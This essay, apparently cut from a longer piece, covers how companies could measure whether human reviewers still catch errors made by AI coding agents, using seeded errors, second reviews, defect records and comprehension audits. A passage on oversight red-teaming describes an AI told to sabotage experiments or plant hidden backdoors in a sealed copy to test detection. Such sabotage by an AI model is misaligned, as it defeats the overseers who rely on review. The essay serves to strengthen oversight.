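Better agents may also weaken review by producing more changes than people can read, and an experiment that keeps workload equal would miss this effect. A larger experiment could vary the workload as well, with four groups instead of two. The stakes of real work would be harder to reproduce. No company would let researchers put errors in 20% of the changes to its live product, so reviewers would have to work on a copy.

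### Why an agent's own errors are too few

A reliable agent makes too few errors for a company to measure how well its reviewers catch them, so the company would need to plant some.

Suppose that d falls from 70% to 50% between two periods. A study with 80% power would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. If it tests at the 5% level, it would report a change one time in 20 when nothing had changed. A standard formula gives the number of known errors that the study needs in each period:

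n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂))]² ÷ (d₁ − d₂)²

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two detection rates and m is their average. With 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the answer is about 93. The number of changes that contain 93 errors depends on the error rate, p:

| Error rate (p) | Changes needed in each period | Time for a team that reviews 400 changes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 465 | About 5 weeks |
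| 2% | 4,650 | About 12 months |
| 0.2% | 46,500 | Almost 10 years |

The developer of the most reliable agent would replace it many times before a team had collected enough of its errors. Smaller declines are even harder to detect. To detect a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of errors reviewers catch, a team would need about 356 known errors per period, or 17,800 changes at an error rate of 2%.

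The company would also have to know about the errors its reviewers missed, and it may not have discovered the recent ones yet. Suppose that agents make 100 errors in each of two periods, and d falls from 70% in the first to 50% in the second. By the time of the count, the company has discovered 90% of the errors its reviewers missed in the first period, but only 30% of those they missed in the second. It would calculate d as 70 ÷ (70 + 27), or 72%, for the first period and 50 ÷ (50 + 15), or 77%, for the second, so d would appear to have risen slightly when it had fallen by 20 percentage points.

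Counting only the escaped errors found within a fixed time after merging, such as three months, would help. If 30% of escaped errors are found that quickly in both periods, the estimates become 89% and 77%. The decline is now visible, but it looks smaller than it is, and both estimates are too high.

Seeded errors avoid both problems, because the researchers choose how many to plant and know where each one is. With one seeded error per 100 changes, a group of 60 reviewers who each read 13 changes a week would together encounter about 94 in 12 weeks. That is enough to compare the groups once, but the study would need another 12 weeks to see whether the gap grows.

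It is better to spread the seeded errors across many reviewers than to give many errors to a few, because some reviewers are more careful than others and each person's results tend to be alike. If each reviewer met nine seeded errors and the correlation between one person's results was 0.1, each group would need about 167 errors, instead of the 93 needed with no correlation.

### How airports measure detection

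Airports have used seeded errors for years. Threat image projection software inserts fake threats, such as weapons, into X-rays of real bags, both to keep screeners alert and to measure their performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the software records whether the screener reported each fake threat. The share reported is the screener's hit rate, which is d for fake threats. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

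At the European airport in the study, the average hit rate was 88%. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the projected images and, after adjusting for how they had chosen the images, found that 34% looked unrealistic. Sometimes the fake item seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Sometimes it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. Of the images that showed loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those that showed a bag.

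Unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate overstates how often screeners would catch real ones. They still consider the rate suitable for comparing screeners, because people who do well on projected threats also do well on a separate certification test. Seeded errors in code would have the same strengths and weaknesses. A team that catches 88% of them may catch a much smaller share of real errors, but a fall from 88% to 70% on equally difficult seeded errors would be good evidence that review had weakened.

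A study that measures the hit rate also needs to measure the false-alarm rate, because a screener could catch every threat by reporting every bag. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that false alarms use up staff time because reported bags go to a second search.

The most realistic seeded errors would come from a project's own history. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests with known bugs from 98 open-source projects to test AI reviewers. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging. The other half were found later, and the researchers traced each of those back to the change that seemed to have introduced it. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have found. A company could use the same method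 to test human reviewers, as long as they couldn't remember or look up the fix.

Errors from public projects may be too easy for a company's own reviewers. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible from the changed lines alone. In two large private codebases at one company, 22.8% were, and finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs.

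A company could use a fixed pool of seeded errors to measure whether its reviewers have changed, and a pool updated with the agent's latest mistakes to measure how well they catch the errors they face now. If d holds steady on the fixed pool but falls on the updated one, the errors have become harder to find.

Reviewers will learn that some errors are tests, and they may start looking for signs of a test instead of faults. Screeners told an earlier researcher that they recognised some projected images because the images looked artificial. Code reviewers could also recognise a test from an unfamiliar author, an odd timestamp or a missing link to the original request, so these details have to match those of a real change.

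Seeding errors also makes errors more common. Suppose an agent makes an error in 0.2% of its changes, and the company adds a seeded error to one change in 100. Reviewers now see errors in about 1.2% of changes, six times as many as before, which may weaken the low-prevalence effect and make the measured d higher than it would be without the test. If the company seeded only one change in 1,000, reviewers would see an error rate closer to normal, but it would take 93,000 changes to collect 93 results. Every company that tests a very reliable agent will have to compromise between keeping the error rate realistic and collecting enough results.

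Feedback can also change what reviewers do, so a company that mainly wants a measurement should wait until the period ends to tell them how they did.

### Consent and safe removal

A study involving the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, shows the risks of planting errors without permission. Two University of Minnesota researchers wanted to know whether someone could hide a flaw in a small, helpful-looking fix to open-source software, so they sent such patches to the kernel's maintainers from anonymous email accounts. The security conference IEEE S&P (2021) had accepted their paper, but in a statement that May its programme committee concluded that the study did not follow established ethical guidelines. The committee criticised the deception, the failure to tell the maintainers afterwards and the risk of adding bugs to critical software. The researchers withdrew the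 paper.

The maintainers also lost time. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a Linux Foundation advisory board rechecked every accepted kernel change it knew of from the paper's authors. One LWN reader noted that the board's report thanked 85 developers for their help. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reports that the foundation asked the university to ensure that people normally consent to any future experiments on them.

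The study was also weak as a measurement. The maintainers accepted none of its three buggy patches, but IEEE S&P found that the reasons for rejecting them were not necessarily related to the bugs, so the rejections don't establish a 100% detection rate. A seeded error should count as caught only if the reviewer points it out. Even three catches out of three would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 30%.

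The committee thought that researchers could have learned at least as much from a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, with far less potential for harm. Reviewers could agree to take part without knowing which changes were faulty.

Companies can use a similar form of consent in real work. On LWN, one reader compared the patches to the fake phishing emails some employers send to test staff. Another replied that someone senior approves those tests and that employees have agreed to rules for using the company's systems. A software company could tell its reviewers that it will plant errors over the next six months, explain who will see the results, and promise not to use the results in performance reviews. Open-source maintainers don't work for the people testing them, so they would have to opt in.

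Seeded errors must never reach users. The company could keep a list of them outside the project and have the merging system check every approved change against it. If a reviewer approves a seeded error, the system would merge a clean version instead. It would also have to stop colleagues and other agents from building on the faulty version before the merge. Planting a dangerous permission prompt is simpler because the experimenters need to change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

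### Estimating missed errors from a second review

A company can also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two people review the same changes independently and comparing what they find. This method doesn't require planting errors.

Suppose that one reviewer finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, and that 18 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 18 of the second reviewer's 24 errors, or 75%. If those 24 are typical of all the errors, the first reviewer's detection rate is 75% overall, and the 30 errors they found are 75% of the total. The total is then 30 ÷ 0.75, or 40:

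estimated total = (errors found by one × errors found by the other) ÷ errors found by both = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 36 different errors, so both missed an estimated four others. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few errors. The 95% confidence interval for the first reviewer's detection rate runs from about 55% to 88%.

The method assumes that one reviewer is no more likely to find an error if the other found it too. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Suppose the same code also contained 20 errors that neither reviewer could spot. The counts of 30, 24 and 18 would not change, and the formula would still give 40 errors and a detection rate of 75% for the first reviewer. But the code would actually contain 60 errors, and the first reviewer would have caught only 50% of them.

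Yang and colleagues found evidence that people and AI tend to miss the same bugs. In its top five comments, the best AI reviewer they tested identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed. In a set with 500 bugs of each kind, the AI would find 719, of which people had caught 398. Someone who used the AI as the second reviewer would therefore estimate the human detection rate at 55%, when in this set it is 50%.

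That 50% comes from the study's design. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs found before and after merging, so human reviewers had caught half of them. They report finding similar numbers of each in their search, but they searched only a limited sample of comments and fixes from each project and filtered it heavily. The 50% is therefore weak evidence of how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work.

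The overlap is a bigger problem for tracking a trend than five percentage points suggests, because the overestimate it causes can grow as agents improve. In the previous section's example of obvious and subtle errors, the detection rate fell from 78% to 45% when the agent stopped making most of its obvious mistakes. Two equally skilled reviewers using this method would estimate a fall from 85% to 60%. The overestimate would grow from 7 to 15 points, hiding part of the decline.

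Analysing obvious and subtle errors separately reduces the bias, if someone can sort them. Choosing a different kind of second reviewer may also help. In Yang and colleagues' data, people were better than AI at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. A second reviewer who runs the program and tries to break it would probably find errors that reading doesn't reveal.

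### Defect records and staged sabotage

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies that use AI to develop AI. One is a retrospective on defects. For a random sample of the AI's work, the company would record what kind of human review it received and how much AI helped with that review. It would also record any defects, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, before release or after release.

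The retrospective counts known defects, and that number depends on the agent, the reviewers and whoever looks for problems later. The count can therefore fall even when review gets worse. Suppose that agents make 100 errors, reviewers catch 70, and the company later discovers half of the other 30, for a total of 85 known defects. If agents then make another 100 errors, reviewers catch only 50, and the company again discovers half of the rest, the total is 75, even though 20 more errors got past review.

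The record shows when each defect was found, so the company can calculate the share found during review. In this example, that share falls from 82% to 67%. Both figures overstate d because they leave out errors that nobody has found, but they still show the decline. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that tests and monitoring may not catch AI and human errors equally well, and they rate the method's feasibility as low to moderate.

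Another proposal is for companies to compare defects across levels of review. This comparison can mislead unless the company assigns those levels at random, because a sensible team reviews its riskiest changes most closely. If 4% of those changes and 2% of the others have defects, close review will seem to have made the code worse.

Another proposal, which Chan and colleagues call oversight red-teaming, comes closer to measuring d. A company instructs an AI to sabotage its work in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems, for example by spoiling an experiment or adding a hidden way into a program. The company then measures the share of these actions that its checks detect. Bodkin and colleagues object that the test, as described, mostly shows whether automated checks work, not whether people understand what the AI is doing.

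The company could calculate a human detection rate from the experiment by recording whether a person or a program caught each action, and how many actions got past the programs and reached a person. That rate would apply only to deliberate sabotage, which may be much harder to spot than an honest mistake. Chan and colleagues also caution that because the experiment is controlled, it shows what the checks can catch and doesn't quite measure oversight in real work.

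Chan and colleagues also suggest software that tracks how researchers spend their time, including the time they spend reviewing AI output. This would measure scrutiny by recording active reading time, which the existing studies lack. It wouldn't measure how hard someone was thinking, and employees may object to software that monitors their screens.

### What comprehension audits measure

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether the people responsible for a piece of work can explain it. Auditors would grade how well those people understand the design, the behaviour of the code, the process, the findings and the analysis, then give an overall grade of pass, conditional pass or fail.

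Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many audits a company would need to find at least one failure. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n audits all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
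|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The figures assume that auditors choose the work at random and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The second assumption will often be wrong, because a team that doesn't understand one part of its code may not understand other parts. Auditors who follow warning signs instead of choosing at random may find a failure sooner, but they can't estimate how common failures are.

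These numbers are small because finding one failure is much easier than measuring a trend. If 22 random audits all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13%. To detect a rise from 10% to 25% with the same power and significance level as before, a company would need about 100 audits in each period. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, so each period's 100 audits would take roughly 4,500.

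In the proposed trial, two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes. To show that the grades are consistent, they should agree at least 90% of the time. But Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the auditors found few gaps, it could mean either that the staff understood their work well or that the audits were bad at finding gaps.

Audit grades may be related to d, although even a perfect audit would not measure d itself. A company could test for this relationship by planting errors in the work of the teams it audits and checking whether teams with better grades catch more of them.

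### A minimum record

Few companies will run a randomised experiment that lasts for months. But most could keep a record that lets them, or outside researchers, rule out some of the explanations for a change in review. For every change in a random sample, it would include:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Separates a change in the agent from a change in the reviewers |
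| Type and severity of each error | Shows whether errors have become subtler and whether reviewers still catch the worst ones |
| Active reading time, including time spent running the code | Measures scrutiny without counting time in the queue |
| Reviewer's experience, in general and with this agent | Separates the effect of experience from that of the date |
| Workload, including the number and length of changes waiting | Shows whether reviewers had time to read more closely |
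| Seeded errors caught and missed, and objections to sound changes | Gives d and the false-alarm rate |
| Defects found later, with the dates of merging and discovery | Allows a fair comparison between older and newer changes |

The record should also include changes that nobody reviewed, or a fall in the share of changes that people review will go unnoticed. For permission prompts, it should include the actions the agent took without asking.

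A company that keeps this record could run an experiment during its next agent upgrade. It could choose at random which teams get the new version first and give every team the same seeded errors for a few months. If the new version makes fewer mistakes and the teams using it start to miss more seeded errors than the other teams, the upgrade is the likely cause. The company would then check reading time and workload to see whether reviewers were relying on the better agent or struggling to keep up with its output.
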